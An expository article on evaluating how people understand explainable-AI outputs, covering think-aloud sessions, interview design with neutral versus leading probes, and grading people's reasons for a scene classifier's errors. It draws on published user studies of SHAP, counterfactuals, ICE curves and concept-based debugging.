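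The participants, drawn from 149 candidates, formed three groups: 13 mushroom experts, 8 students with a background in computing or data, and 18 students of the social sciences and humanities. Most of the experts held official certification to identify mushrooms. The students attended in person and the experts by video call.

Everyone saw a presentation of 14 slides. Besides text, it contained material of quite different kinds, and only some of it was global:

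| Material | What it described | Global or local |
|---|---|---|
| Histograms, box plots, bar charts and summary statistics | The mushroom data | Neither, because it left out the model |
| SHAP swarm plot | How features pushed the model's output across many mushrooms | Global |
| Averaged LIME chart | The average influence of feature values on the output | Global |
| SHAP waterfall chart | How features pushed the output for one mushroom | Local |
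| Counterfactual table | Changes that would turn one mushroom's prediction from poisonous to edible | Local |
| Two Anchor rules, one per class | Conditions under which the model nearly always predicts that class | Built around one example, but applies to every mushroom that meets the conditions |

SHAP and LIME score how much each feature contributed to an output. The Anchor rules come closest to the sofa pattern. According to one slide, the AI would predict "edible" with 97.2% certainty for mushrooms that met all the listed conditions. The word "certainty" could mislead readers into thinking it means how sure the model is about one mushroom, or even how safe the mushroom is to eat.

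In the first task, participants answered up to 17 questions about the slides while thinking aloud. The students then classified three mushrooms using what they had learned. The second task was to rank the slides by usefulness and remove any that didn't help, and the third was to suggest improvements. The experts did not classify the mushrooms or rearrange the slides.

To prepare participants, the team played a recording of someone thinking aloud about an unrelated website, so that the example wouldn't suggest how to read the slides. They also kept the current question in view on a sheet of paper. When someone fell silent, the interviewer asked something like "What are you currently looking at?" This is fairly neutral, but Ericsson and Simon say people often have to observe themselves before they can report things such as where they are looking, which they don't have to do when told to "keep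 talking."

Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, report that the three groups used the explanations very differently. The experts used them to check the data against what they knew about mushrooms. When a slide conflicted with that knowledge, they stopped interpreting it and talked about the biology of mushrooms instead. Bobek and colleagues call this "omission" and found it only among the experts. Some seemed to be covering for not understanding the chart, while others argued that the features shown were no use for identifying a species. Many experts also speculated about how the model worked and how better data could improve it.

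The wording of the main question may have contributed to this. The researchers asked what a visualisation showed about how to tell edible mushrooms from inedible or poisonous ones. All the experts replied that toxicity depends on the species, which is a sensible answer to a question about mushrooms. Asking how *the model* distinguishes the mushrooms might have kept more of the experts focused on the slide.

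Bobek and colleagues report that the students tried to decode the charts on the slides but seldom connected them to the underlying data or to real mushrooms. Being good at reading charts made no significant difference. The humanities and social science students found the explanations rather incomprehensible, while the computing students found them rather understandable but needed some effort to interpret them. In all three groups, most people said these were the hardest visualisations they had ever seen. Some students trusted the AI enough to set aside their own knowledge of mushrooms, though they may have been more deferential because the researchers taught at their university.

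The Anchor rules did comparatively well. Both groups of students generally found them readable and useful, and nobody removed them. But everyone saw them last, after the more difficult charts, which may have helped.

These findings describe what people talked about and how they rated the slides, but not how many questions they answered correctly. Scores on the three classification problems wouldn't show whether people understood the explanations, because the model was right 99.97% of the time and a student who knew mushrooms could match its predictions without that understanding. The model also made too few mistakes to be much use for studying how people explain errors. But because the transcripts are public, another team could write an answer key for the swarm plot or the Anchor rules and check how each participant read them.

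### When speaking changes what people attend to

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) used think-aloud sessions to investigate why people's ratings of explanations did not match their performance. Their simulated AI judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage. It explained each judgement with either four photographs of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised, so both kinds of explanation were local.

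In an online experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's judgements. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% preferred the AI that showed photographs of similar plates. In a second experiment, people saw the AI's recommendation and made their own judgements. Of the 65 who also saw explanations, 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the AI was wrong, they were right 48% of the time with the lists and 63% of the time with the photographs.

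For the think-aloud study, Buçinca and colleagues gave the second task to 11 people, most of them graduate students, and interviewed them afterwards. One participant took the similar photographs as data backing up the AI. Another said that an AI that could recognise steak probably knew more than they did about its fat content. People were also more forgiving of a mistake if they could see why an AI might make it.

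But eight of the 11 preferred the photographs, while most people who did the same task online had the opposite preference. Many said the photographs made the AI's errors easier to spot, yet they agreed with its wrong recommendations more often when they saw photographs. That also conflicts with the online result, so the sessions didn't really explain the mismatch they were meant to investigate.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud caused the reversal. Online, people could glance at an explanation and move on, but having to talk about it may have made them engage with it, much as the prediction task had. The reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 11 people in the lab had a 37% probability of preferring photographs, the rate in the online study, eight or more would prefer them only about 2% of the time. But the two groups were different kinds of people in different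 settings, and nobody in the lab did the task silently, so the study can't show that speaking made the difference.

The suspicion may not contradict the meta-analysis, which found no overall effect on performance and didn't measure which explanation people prefer. The participants may also have been doing more than thinking aloud. One said that a cake probably had more than 30% fat "because it's cake", then compared it with the other pictures and agreed with the AI. This sounds more like someone explaining their reasoning to a listener than like the fragments Ericsson and Simon describe, although researchers may be more likely to quote tidy remarks.

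How much this matters in a study of explanation patterns depends on the question. Some extra attention does little harm if the researcher wants to know whether people can understand the sofa rule when they attend to it. But a think-aloud session may make people look more careful than they are, which is a problem if the researcher wants to know whether they would read the rule properly in everyday use.

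### Reports of thoughts and reports of causes

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't report what caused their judgements. They reviewed experiments in which participants explained their own behaviour no more accurately than observers did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who give a cause may be relying on a theory of what would plausibly lead someone to act that way, rather than remembering their own thinking. With the sofa rule, a participant who answered "living room" because the photograph looked like one could easily say, sincerely, that they had followed the rule.

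Ericsson and Simon accept these findings but blame the way the researchers asked. Some questions, such as "Why do you suppose you did?", invite people to theorise. The researchers also asked how participants would have reacted in different circumstances, or why they had behaved differently from people in another group, which participants could not answer from memory of their own thinking. In most of the studies, the questions came too late for the relevant thoughts to still be in short-term memory. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accept that people know what they are attending to, what they plan to do and the intermediate results of their thinking, which is roughly what a think-aloud session records.

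This reply defends think-aloud better than it explains what went wrong in those experiments. Ericsson and Simon admit that they can only speculate about what participants were attending to, because the studies provide little data on it. They also give no grounds for trusting a participant's stated reason unless the participant had it in mind at the time.

A transcript is therefore good evidence of what a participant noticed and how they read it. In the invented recording, "ninety percent of living rooms have a sofa" is strong evidence of a reversed reading because nobody prompted it. If the participant had only said yes to the question "Do you think 90% of living rooms have a sofa?", the evidence would be much weaker, since the idea could have come from the facilitator. Even the unprompted remark doesn't show that the misreading led to the answer. The participant may have chosen "living room"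 as soon as they saw the sofa, regardless of how they understood the percentage.

Silence is also hard to interpret. People recognise familiar things without going through steps they can report, so someone who glances at the photograph and says "living room" may or may not have used the rule. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol is relatively reliable "only for what it positively contains".

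Only a comparison with a control group can show whether the rule affects people's answers. Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, combined think-aloud sessions with a controlled study of explanations for a model that recognises emotions in speech. Participants appreciated having several kinds of explanation, but highlighting the important parts of the recording did not help them. They did benefit from hearing how the voice would sound with a different emotion and from descriptions of cues such as loudness.

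## Semi-structured interviews: probing what people believe the pattern says

A think-aloud recording contains only what participants happen to mention. Someone can work through "if sofa then living room" without mentioning photographs that have no sofa. They may believe the model needs a sofa to predict "living room", know that it doesn't, or never have thought about it. In a semi-structured interview, the researcher asks everyone the same main questions and can follow up on their answers. This can reveal which cases participants think a pattern covers, what else they think could lead to the same prediction, and how sure they are.

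But a question can also create the understanding the researcher wants to measure, as a facilitator's "Why ninety percent?" can in a think-aloud session.

Survey researchers have faced this problem since the 1980s, when they began interviewing people about how they understood draft survey questions. Willis (1999), in *Cognitive Interviewing*, gives the example of a person thinking aloud while working out how many times they talked to a doctor in the past year. The person doesn't know whether to count a chiropractor, a neighbour who is a doctor, or visits to their children's paediatrician. In an ordinary survey they would probably just have given a number, and nobody would have noticed the confusion. Willis presents probing as the alternative to thinking aloud. After the person has answered, the interviewer uses follow-up probes, such as asking "How did you arrive at that answer?" or having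 the person repeat the question in their own words.

Willis finds that people answer probes readily, whereas many people asked to think aloud wander off the subject or answer without elaborating. He accepts that probes can bias the replies, and recommends listing every reasonable possibility instead of suggesting one. For example, "Did you think the question was asking just about physicians?" invites a yes, so the interviewer should ask whether the person thought it was only about physicians or about any health professional. In *Think-aloud Interviews and Cognitive Labs*, a training module on how people answer test questions, Leighton and Lehman recommend think-aloud interviews for measuring how people solve problems and cognitive labs, which rely more on probing, for measuring what people comprehend.

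### An interview guide for the sofa rule

An interview guide for the sofa rule can have four main questions, ordered from most open to most specific so that each reveals as little as possible about the later ones.

| Step | Neutral wording | Leading wording | What the leading wording spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain it back | "Imagine a friend hasn't seen this rule. How would you explain it to them?" | "So the model picks 'living room' for 90% of photos with a sofa. Can you put that in your own words?" | The participant only has to rephrase a correct reading |
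| Say when it would fail | "Does the model always do what this rule describes, or does it sometimes do something else?" | "What about a bedroom with a sofa in it?" | The interviewer has supplied the exception |
| Say what it doesn't tell you | "Is there anything about how the model picks 'living room' that you can't tell from this rule, or does the rule cover everything?" | "The rule doesn't cover photos without a sofa, does it?" | A participant who just agrees seems to have noticed the gap |
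| Meet a counterexample | "The model labelled this photo 'living room'. Does that fit what you told me, or not?" | "There's no sofa here, so how would you correct your explanation?" | The participant learns that their explanation is wrong and may change it to be polite |

Explaining a rule back is the easiest of these to do without understanding. "If there's a sofa, it's a living room" repeats the words of the rule and could be about the model or about rooms. The interviewer can ask what the participant means by "it's a living room". If the participant has mentioned the 90%, the interviewer can also ask "90% of what?" If they haven't, the interviewer must wait until they have finished before asking this, and the researcher should mark the reply as prompted.

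Answers to the question about failure may not distinguish exceptions to the rule from the model's mistakes. A participant who says "it fails when the sofa's in a bedroom" could mean either. The interviewer can find out by asking which label the model would give that photograph. "Bedroom" means the participant is thinking of an exception to the rule, while "living room" means they are thinking of a mistake. The interviewer doesn't pursue mistakes here because they need separate questions.

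When asked what the rule leaves out, people may say something true but vague, such as "how the computer works". The interviewer can then ask about particular gaps, for example, "From this rule, does the sofa matter more to the model than other objects, less, or can't you tell?" This question lists every possible answer, as Willis recommends, but it also draws attention to the gap, so it can show that a participant recognises a limit when asked about it, not that they would have noticed it alone.

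The counterexample needs the most preparation. One photograph should have no attributed sofa and the prediction "living room", and another should have an attributed sofa and a different prediction. Neither contradicts the pattern, but the first conflicts with the belief that the model needs a sofa, and the second with the belief that a sofa guarantees the label. A participant who has understood the rule can therefore say that nothing needs to change, which is why the leading version of the question does so much harm. Some people will wrongly throw out the rule after a single exception. The set should also include a photograph that fully fits the rule, or participants will learn to expect a problem with every new photograph.

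How strictly the interviewer follows the script depends on the purpose. Adams and Wieman (2010), in *Development and Validation of Instruments to Measure Learning of Expert-Like Thinking*, describe how to build a test of how effective teaching is. According to *think alouds*, a set of notes summarising their method, they allow some probing in less structured interviews to locate particular misconceptions, but warn against questions that direct the student. A study of patterns could begin the same way, with a few exploratory interviews, and use participants' misreadings as the wrong options in the written test. In the main study, where the researcher wants to compare participants, the probes should be more uniform. Willis favours mixing scripted probes with ones the interviewer thinks of during the conversation, because the most productive questions often come from what the person has just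 said.

### Scored questions first, and no feedback

Participants answer the scored questions before any probing. Suppose a participant believes that the model never predicts "living room" without a sofa. When the interviewer asks what the rule leaves out, the participant realises that the rule covers only photographs with a sofa. If the scored question about scope came next, they would get it right, and the score would measure what they had learned from the interview. When the scored question comes first, the answer sheet contains the mistake and the recording shows how the participant corrected it.

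The scored questions also influence the interview, since a "cannot tell" option suggests to participants that explanations have gaps. This is a smaller problem because everyone sees the same options, while interviews differ from one participant to the next.

If the interviewer leaves the probes until the end, people may have forgotten what they were thinking. This is mainly a problem for questions about the past, such as "How did you arrive at that answer?" Most questions in the guide depend less on memory because they are about what the participant believes now, with the rule still in front of them. For the others, the interviewer can put the participant's answer sheet back on the table or replay a few seconds of the recording.

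The interviewer must also avoid confirming answers. If participants hear "exactly" after explaining the rule back, they will build on that reading for the rest of the session, and the researcher can't find out how firmly they held it. If they hear "Are you sure?", they take it to mean that they were wrong. Even a neutral probe gives the answer away if the interviewer uses it only after mistakes. The interviewer should ask the same follow-up after right and wrong answers, and can go through the correct answers once the session is over.

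Researchers can measure how much the interview itself taught people by comparing two groups. One group is interviewed and then answers scored questions about a new pattern, such as a rule about beds. The other group takes a break instead of the interview and then answers the same questions. If the interviewed group does better, the interview has probably improved their reading of patterns in general.

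### Nine interviews about credit decisions

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied what people do when an explanation doesn't contain something they want to know. They interviewed nine adults who had applied for a credit card but had no formal training in machine learning. Each interview lasted 70 to 90 minutes. The researchers stopped at nine because the later interviews added little new.

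The participants read about Alex, an applicant for a higher credit limit. A neural network had given him a score of 31 out of 100, and he needed 50 for approval. The network used six factors, such as the percentage of repayments made on time. Participants saw three local explanations of Alex's score, one at a time. A feature importance chart showed how far each factor had pushed the score up or down. A counterfactual gave the smallest set of changes that would have produced a different outcome. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves showed how Alex's score would change if one factor varied and the others stayed the same.

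Participants had two minutes with each explanation, then answered four questions using only that explanation and said how they reached each answer. No explanation contained enough information to answer all four. The numbers below show how many of the nine participants, according to Xuan and colleagues, drew an answer from an explanation that could not support it.

| Question | Feature importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
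|---|---|---|---|
| Which three factors had the biggest impact on the score? | Answerable | 7 | 9 |
| Did this factor's current value count for or against Alex? | Answerable | 4 | 6 |
| If this factor increased, would the score rise or fall? | 4 | 1 | Answerable |
| What could Alex change to get a score of 50? | 3 | Answerable | Answerable |

Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. To work out what it didn't show, they relied on assumptions about how the explanation worked. One assumed that the factor with the steepest ICE curve had affected Alex's score most. Seven assumed that the factors in the counterfactual were the most important ones. Four assumed that increasing a factor that had counted against Alex would help him. All nine also assumed that the trends in Alex's curves applied to other applicants.

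Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, by analogy with leaky abstractions in software, where a programmer has to know details the software was supposed to hide. An explanation hides how it was made, which causes no problem until the reader wants to know something beyond the explanation's scope. A person has to know how the method produces a curve to see that the curve's steepness doesn't measure importance. The sofa rule is also leaky. Its wording doesn't show that "sofa" means an object to which POEM traced part of the prediction, so a reader who sees a sofa in the photograph will assume that the rule applies.

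Xuan and colleagues say that participants rarely concluded that the information was unavailable, but their table gives this claim only partial support. It lists an unsupported assumption in 34 of 63 cases (nine people with seven unanswerable questions each), and they don't report what happened in the other 29. The wording of the questions may also have encouraged people to answer. "Which three features had the biggest impact?" presupposes that the explanation shows this, and "higher or lower" leaves out "can't tell". By Willis's standard these are leading questions, and a polite participant might answer because the interviewer seemed to expect it.

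### Whether the missing explanation corrected the misreading

In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations side by side, which together answered every question. Even so, participants didn't reliably correct their earlier answers. They tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. One participant had ranked the factors using the ICE curves, then saw that the feature importance chart seemed to match and took this as proof that the curves showed importance. Another couldn't understand the feature importance chart, so they ignored it and kept using the curves.

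In the third stage, participants questioned a chatbot about one explanation of their choice. The chatbot replied with whichever explanation suited the question, without pointing out that the one they had chosen couldn't answer it. Participants often kept their misreadings after this stage too. One person read about feature importance and still thought the factors in the counterfactual were the important ones. Another saw that the ranking for all applicants differed from Alex's and found it "very confusing".

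The interviews therefore suggest that people often keep their first misreading even after they are given the missing explanation. Xuan and colleagues support this with examples but don't report how many people changed their minds. Participants had already defended their answers aloud to an interviewer, which may have made them slower to give them up than someone reading the charts at home.

For the next study, Xuan and colleagues built a new chatbot, the Explanation Navigator. It identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can support an answer. If it can't, the chatbot explains why and shows one that can. For example, if a user looking at an ICE curve asks which factor matters most, the chatbot explains that the curve can't compare factors because it comes from varying one factor at a time. It then shows a feature importance chart.

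Xuan and colleagues tested the chatbot online with 316 people. About half saw feature importance charts, and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the explanation with a short note, to use a restricted chatbot that explained limits but offered no second explanation, or to use the full Navigator. The chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the explanation didn't contain the answer, so the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

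| Correct answers | Explanation only | Limits explained | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, within scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Feature importance, out of scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE curves, out of scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The first column shows that leading questions from interviewers can't be the whole reason people read too much into explanations. These participants could choose "cannot tell", and the instructions told them to judge whether the chart gave enough information. Most still gave a definite answer to questions the chart couldn't answer. On feature importance, they did about as well as someone ticking boxes at random, who would get roughly 28%.

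Explaining the limits improved out-of-scope answers significantly, and adding the second explanation improved them again. The chatbot groups had an advantage, because their instructions told them to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and suggested questions about this. With the full Navigator, within-scope answers also improved by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation. This suggests that participants had not simply learned to tick "cannot tell" more often, which should have made those answers worse. The two chatbot groups spent similar amounts of time chatting (6.4 and 7.4 minutes), so extra time is unlikely to account for much of the difference between them.

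(Xuan and colleagues' overall scores for feature importance are less reliable. With four questions at 67.6% and six at 28.7%, the explanation-only group should average 44.3%, but the paper gives 49.3%.)

No group received the second explanation without also being told the first one's limits. Xuan and colleagues left this condition out because the interviews had already shown that it wasn't enough, so the evidence for that still comes from nine people. The online study also didn't test participants before they used the chatbot. Some may never have formed a misreading, in which case the Navigator prevented mistakes as well as correcting them.

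### From single decisions to global patterns

Both studies used explanations of single decisions, and Xuan and colleagues leave global explanations to future work. The tendency to answer questions that an explanation leaves open very probably carries over to global explanations. In the 2023 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, most people missed the limits of two global explanations, even though "cannot infer" was one of the possible answers.

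People may make different mistakes with global patterns. All nine interviewees assumed that one applicant's curves applied to everyone. A reader of a global pattern starts with a claim about many images and is more likely to make the opposite mistake of treating the pattern as the reason for one particular prediction. Participants in the 2023 experiment did something like this when they used a chart of overall importance to decide whether a factor had raised or lowered one person's risk. The credit explanations also included nothing like support or confidence, so the interviews can't show how people misread a figure such as 90%.

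None of these studies tested whether the remedy works for patterns. For the sofa rule, the statement of limits might be "This rule covers only photos with a sofa, so it doesn't show how often the model picks 'living room' without one." The complementary information would be the count, 170 of 350. An experiment could give one group the statement, a second the count and a third both. This design would include the condition that the online study lacked.

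### Choosing whom to interview

Dadvar and colleagues claimed that POEM's patterns build trust among end users and help experts debug. Interviews with one group can't support the claim about the other.

Lay users are the natural choice for the first claim. Questions for them need everyday words, such as "the label the computer gave" for "prediction". Lay users already expect late payments to count against a credit applicant and sofas to be in living rooms, so they can give a sensible account of an explanation they have barely read. The interview should therefore include at least one pattern that contradicts common sense. Language can matter too. In *ContextualSHAP*, a 2025 paper on adding written text to feature importance charts, some participants particularly valued having the explanations in their native language. Lay participants also showed the clearest rise in how understandable they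 found the explanations, as measured by ratings rather than tests.

Domain experts know the subject but not necessarily the model. The mushroom experts in Kraków responded to difficult charts by talking about biology, and an interior designer could easily do the same with sofas. The interviewer can limit this by naming the model in every question. Experts may also want something different from an explanation. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, collected questionnaires from nine specialists in law and AI and interviewed six legal professionals about explanations of a credit decision. The specialists found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on whether an explanation complied with European data protection law depended closely on whether it would help people exercise their rights. A lawyer asked what the sofa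 rule leaves out might correctly reply that it gives no grounds for contesting a decision, but this wouldn't show whether they had understood the 90%.

Model developers know the vocabulary, but many will take "confidence" in its usual machine-learning sense, so the interviewer should say "the share of sofa images" instead. Developers may also answer from what they know about the network, and need a reminder to use only the rule. The interviewer should still ask them the explain-back question, since earlier research cited by Xuan and colleagues found widespread misuse of interpretability tools among data scientists.

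If a study compares these groups, it should word the pattern identically for all of them and change only the interviewer's vocabulary. Otherwise a difference in understanding could come from the wording. Researchers should also record education and past participation in similar studies. In the 2023 experiment, Xuan and colleagues found that people with more education did better on both stated and unspecified information, so a sample of graduates can make a pattern look clearer than it is. Of the 200 participants, 75 had already taken part in studies of explainable AI. The statistical model linked this experience to better scores on stated information, but the average scores with and without it were almost identical (2.50 and 2.51 out of 4).

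## Asking people why the model was wrong

A participant can read "if sofa then living room" correctly, know what it leaves open, and still give a false reason for one of the model's mistakes. For example, shown a photograph that the dataset labels "bedroom" and the model labelled "living room", the participant might say, "There's a sofa in the corner, and this model goes by sofas." This is a sensible use of the rule, but if POEM traced the prediction to the bed, the sofa may have had nothing to do with it. More questions about the 90% wouldn't expose the error, because the participant already understands that figure.

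Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, use a distinction from software engineering between a failure, which is the incorrect behaviour someone observes, and a bug, which is its cause. A participant who says "It called a bedroom a living room" has only described the failure. An inferred reason is a participant's claim about the bug, so the researcher has to know the bug to score it. The researcher can't learn it from the counts behind the earlier questions, which show that 27 predictions disagree with the label but not why.

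### Sorting the 27 mistakes

Suppose the researcher studies all 27 photographs, along with the regions that POEM traced, and sorts them by cause. An invented answer key might look like this:

| Cause | Photographs | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| A bedroom contains a sofa | 14 | The model |
| A bed looks like a sofa | 8 | The model and the explanation |
| The dataset has the wrong label | 5 | The dataset |

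The rule helps most with the 14 bedrooms. A sofa counts towards "living room", and nothing else in the photograph outweighed it. Even this explanation is provisional until the researcher runs the model on the photograph without the sofa.

For POEM to attribute a sofa to the eight photographs of beds, two errors must have occurred. Its segmentation model labelled the beds as sofas, and the classifier's sofa filter responded to them. A participant who trusts the explanation will search the photograph for a sofa that isn't there. The researcher should record separately whether participants notice that the beds resemble sofas and whether they notice that the explanation misnames the object.

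Wrong names like these also occur in newer explanation methods. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines short descriptions that language models write of the features inside another language model. An annotator inspected 60 cases in which a feature had missed a sentence in Serbian. In 92% of them, the description at least partly fitted the examples that activated the feature most strongly, but didn't reliably predict how the feature would respond to other inputs. Similarly, a filter that responds most strongly to sofas could also respond to some beds.

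The model was right about the five photographs with wrong labels. Correcting the labels would raise the pattern accuracy from 85% to about 88% (158 of 180). A participant who invents a fault in the model to explain these photographs has given a false reason, even if it fits the rule well.

The categories, but not the numbers, come from POEM's own examples. Dadvar and colleagues show a few photographs that fit the sofa pattern but that the model wrongly classified as living rooms instead of bedrooms or kitchens. They describe these as bedrooms with a sofa or beds similar to one. Their examples of doubtful labels come from a different pattern, which links shelves to coffee shops. In four photographs with an attributed shelf, the model predicted "restaurant" instead. They consider one of these a mistake and suspect that the other three are mislabelled as restaurants. The model's prediction matches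 the label in those three, so a wrong label would hide a mistake, whereas in the five sofa photographs a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as a mistake. Dadvar and colleagues judged all of these causes by eye.

Sorting by eye is a form of diagnosis, which even specialists find difficult. In *DECODE* (2026), three experts chose categories to describe why automated interpretations of a model's features had failed. Their labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65 against a reference set on macro-F1, an average over the categories in which 1 is perfect. The reference labels were also a matter of judgement, because one author chose them after consulting rationales from a language model. At least two people should therefore sort the 27 photographs independently, and if a test on the model contradicts their sorting, the test result should take precedence.

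### Collecting a reason

The interviewer shows the participant a photograph, the dataset's label and the model's prediction, and asks, "What do you think happened here?" Asking "Why did the model get this wrong?" would be more natural, but it implies that the model was wrong, which rules out an incorrect label before the participant has considered it.

The participant gives one reason before seeing the pattern and another with the pattern beside the photograph. The first reason is a baseline, since many people will mention the sofa without help. Even more will probably mention it after reading the pattern, because they will be looking for sofas. That increase can be mistaken for better understanding. A participant who answers "there's a sofa in the bedroom" every time is correct for 14 of the 27 photographs (52%) without having examined any of them.

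Using four photographs from each group lowers that participant's score to 4 out of 12. The researcher should also report the score for each cause separately, since a pattern could help people explain errors on bedrooms that contain sofas but make them worse at spotting wrong labels. As with prediction questions, a control group should do the same task and give both reasons without seeing the pattern.

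After the second reason, the interviewer asks, "What could I show you that would change your mind?" Two participants who both blamed the sofa for the error may answer differently. One might reply, "If you covered the sofa and it still came out as living room," which treats the reason as a claim about the model that could be false. Another might say, "Nothing, you can see the sofa right there," which takes the sofa's presence as proof that it caused the error.

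Finally, the participant predicts what the model will do with an altered version of the photograph and which new photographs it will get wrong. They must make these predictions before seeing any results, because almost any result can seem to fit a reason afterwards.

### Plausible, consistent or confirmed

A researcher can grade reasons by how much evidence supports them. A reason is *plausible* if it could have led a model to make this prediction, given what the photograph shows. It is *consistent with the pattern* if neither the rule nor POEM's attribution contradicts it. It is *confirmed by intervention* if changing the thing it refers to changes the model's output as the reason implies.

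For a bedroom that contains a sofa, three reasons might fare as follows:

| Reason | Plausible | Consistent with the pattern | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It ignored the sofa and went by the carpet." | Yes | No, because a sofa filter contributed to the prediction | Nothing, if the attribution is right |
| "Those curtains belong in a living room." | Yes | Yes, because the pattern doesn't mention curtains | Changing the curtains changes the prediction |
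| "The sofa outweighed the bed." | Yes | Yes | Removing the sofa changes the prediction |

Consistency with the rule is a weak test, since blaming the curtains for the model's error fits the rule as well as blaming the sofa. A participant who uses the rule fluently has shown only that they can construct a story the rule allows, which isn't enough for full marks.

The simplest intervention is masking, in which the researcher covers the sofa and runs the model again. If the prediction changes to "bedroom", the sofa probably made the difference in this photograph. If it remains "living room", the sofa wasn't necessary for the prediction, although it may still have raised the score. However, a grey rectangle in the middle of a room is unusual input for a classifier and could change the prediction for reasons unrelated to sofas. The researcher should therefore also cover an area of the same size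 elsewhere in the photograph. Replacing the sofa with floor and wall looks more natural, but the editing software may alter other things too.

Masking doesn't suit the other two causes. Covering a bed that looks like a sofa also removes the best evidence that the room is a bedroom, so the result would be hard to interpret. It would be more useful to add pillows and a headboard so that the object looks more like a bed. If the prediction then changes to "bedroom", the resemblance to a sofa becomes a much more likely explanation for the error. To check a suspected wrong label, researchers should ask several people who have seen neither the label nor the prediction to name the room, because editing the photograph can't show whether its label is correct.

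Editing one photograph doesn't show that the same cause explains the model's errors on others. To test this, the researcher can show the participant 20 new photographs, all with an attributed sofa, and ask them to pick out the ten that the model got wrong. "Because there was a sofa" doesn't help them choose, since every photograph has one. A participant who thinks that the model fails when the sofa takes up more of the picture than the bed can use that to choose, and will beat chance if it is true. They might also beat chance because large sofas happen to appear in photographs that the model gets wrong for another reason, so the researcher still needs to edit the photographs.

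People can easily overgeneralize from a set of errors. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) evaluates tools that search for groups of images on which a model does badly, and tests whether people can make sense of those groups. Different users formed different hypotheses from the same group. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched it.

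In the sofa example, "bedrooms with a sofa" describes 14 of the 27 supposed mistakes, more than half. But the model also gave another label to 20 images with an attributed sofa. Suppose 16 of these are bedrooms that it labelled correctly. Then it got 16 of 30 bedrooms with sofas right, and a participant who concluded that it can't handle them would be wrong. Participants need to see the model's successes as well as its errors to find this out.

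### Practitioners and planted bugs

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) planted the causes of the model's errors in advance, so they knew more about them than researchers who have to work them out from photographs. They held one-hour sessions with 18 machine-learning practitioners. Six had built at most one image model, and seven had more than four years' experience building them.

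The participants took over a model that an intern had supposedly trained to recognise ten species of bird. They had to decide whether a company could use it, while explaining aloud what they were doing. Balayn and colleagues had planted bugs in the model through their choice of training images. For example, every training image of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus, and no other training image did. When the cactus was missing from a test image, the model could fail to recognise the bird. With some bugs, the model made correct predictions for a poor reason, such as recognising hooded mergansers by the water around them.

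Participants could examine heatmaps of single images and lists of concepts for each class. For each concept, the lists included the share of the class's predictions that involved it and the share of those predictions that were correct. The first measure is not among POEM's three fractions, and the second is pattern accuracy. Participants earned one point for finding a bug and suggesting a suitable fix, or half a point for describing the bug well without a suitable fix.

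On average, participants found 3.5 bugs with fixes, and the most successful found seven. They had some help, since the researchers let them explore first and then discussed four particular failures with them. Participants did not think of bugs behind correct predictions until prompted. Three experienced participants found fewer than two bugs each, apparently because they understood looking for bugs differently. Balayn and colleagues left these three out of their plots and don't say whether the average includes them.

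Some participants arrived at false reasons. They assumed that whatever the heatmap highlighted in a correctly classified image was a good feature, so they judged the features in misclassified images to be bad. Both assumptions can be wrong, because a bad feature, such as a cactus, can lead to a correct answer and a good feature can appear in an error. Participants reconsidered when the researchers warned them about this. Others based a reason on very few images and never checked it. One participant noticed in a few images that the model relied on colour, confirmed this by looking at other species, and then stopped without working out which colours and species were involved or looking for other bugs.

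The lists of concepts could also mislead people when an interesting feature applied to only a few images. But they helped participants explain errors that they could not explain from a single photograph. Participants learned from the lists that the model associated red with pine grosbeaks. They then looked at the only American goldfinch it had classified as a pine grosbeak and saw that the brightness of the picture had made the bird look red. Participants should use the sofa rule in almost the same way, taking the general tendency from the pattern and looking for the particular cause in the photograph.

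Nobody changed the brightness to see whether the prediction would change, so by the grades above this reason is consistent but unconfirmed. The tool did not let participants edit images. Participants who wondered what the model would do without a cactus could search for existing images with and without one, but such images differ in many other ways. Only half the participants used the search.

The study also had no group that worked without explanations, so it can't show how many bugs practitioners would have found just by looking at the images. Balayn and colleagues point out that the suggested fixes were more precise than those in their earlier interviews, where people saw fewer types of explanation, but those interviews used a different task and a different model.

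### Recognising and predicting errors

People have to recognise an error before they can explain it. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) asked 96 English speakers to judge a model's classifications of handwritten digits. Half the digits were the familiar 0 to 9, and half came from Kannada, an Indian script that participants were unlikely to know. For each script, participants saw 12 correct classifications and 9 mistakes, each with a local explanation consisting of three similar examples from the training data. Before starting each script, they saw a typical image of each digit with its name.

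Participants identified 77% of the model's mistakes on familiar digits but only 43% of those on Kannada digits. For correct classifications, they identified nearly 100% and 90% respectively. These last two figures exclude ratings in the middle of the scale, and the figures for mistakes probably do too, so we can't tell from them how often people were undecided.

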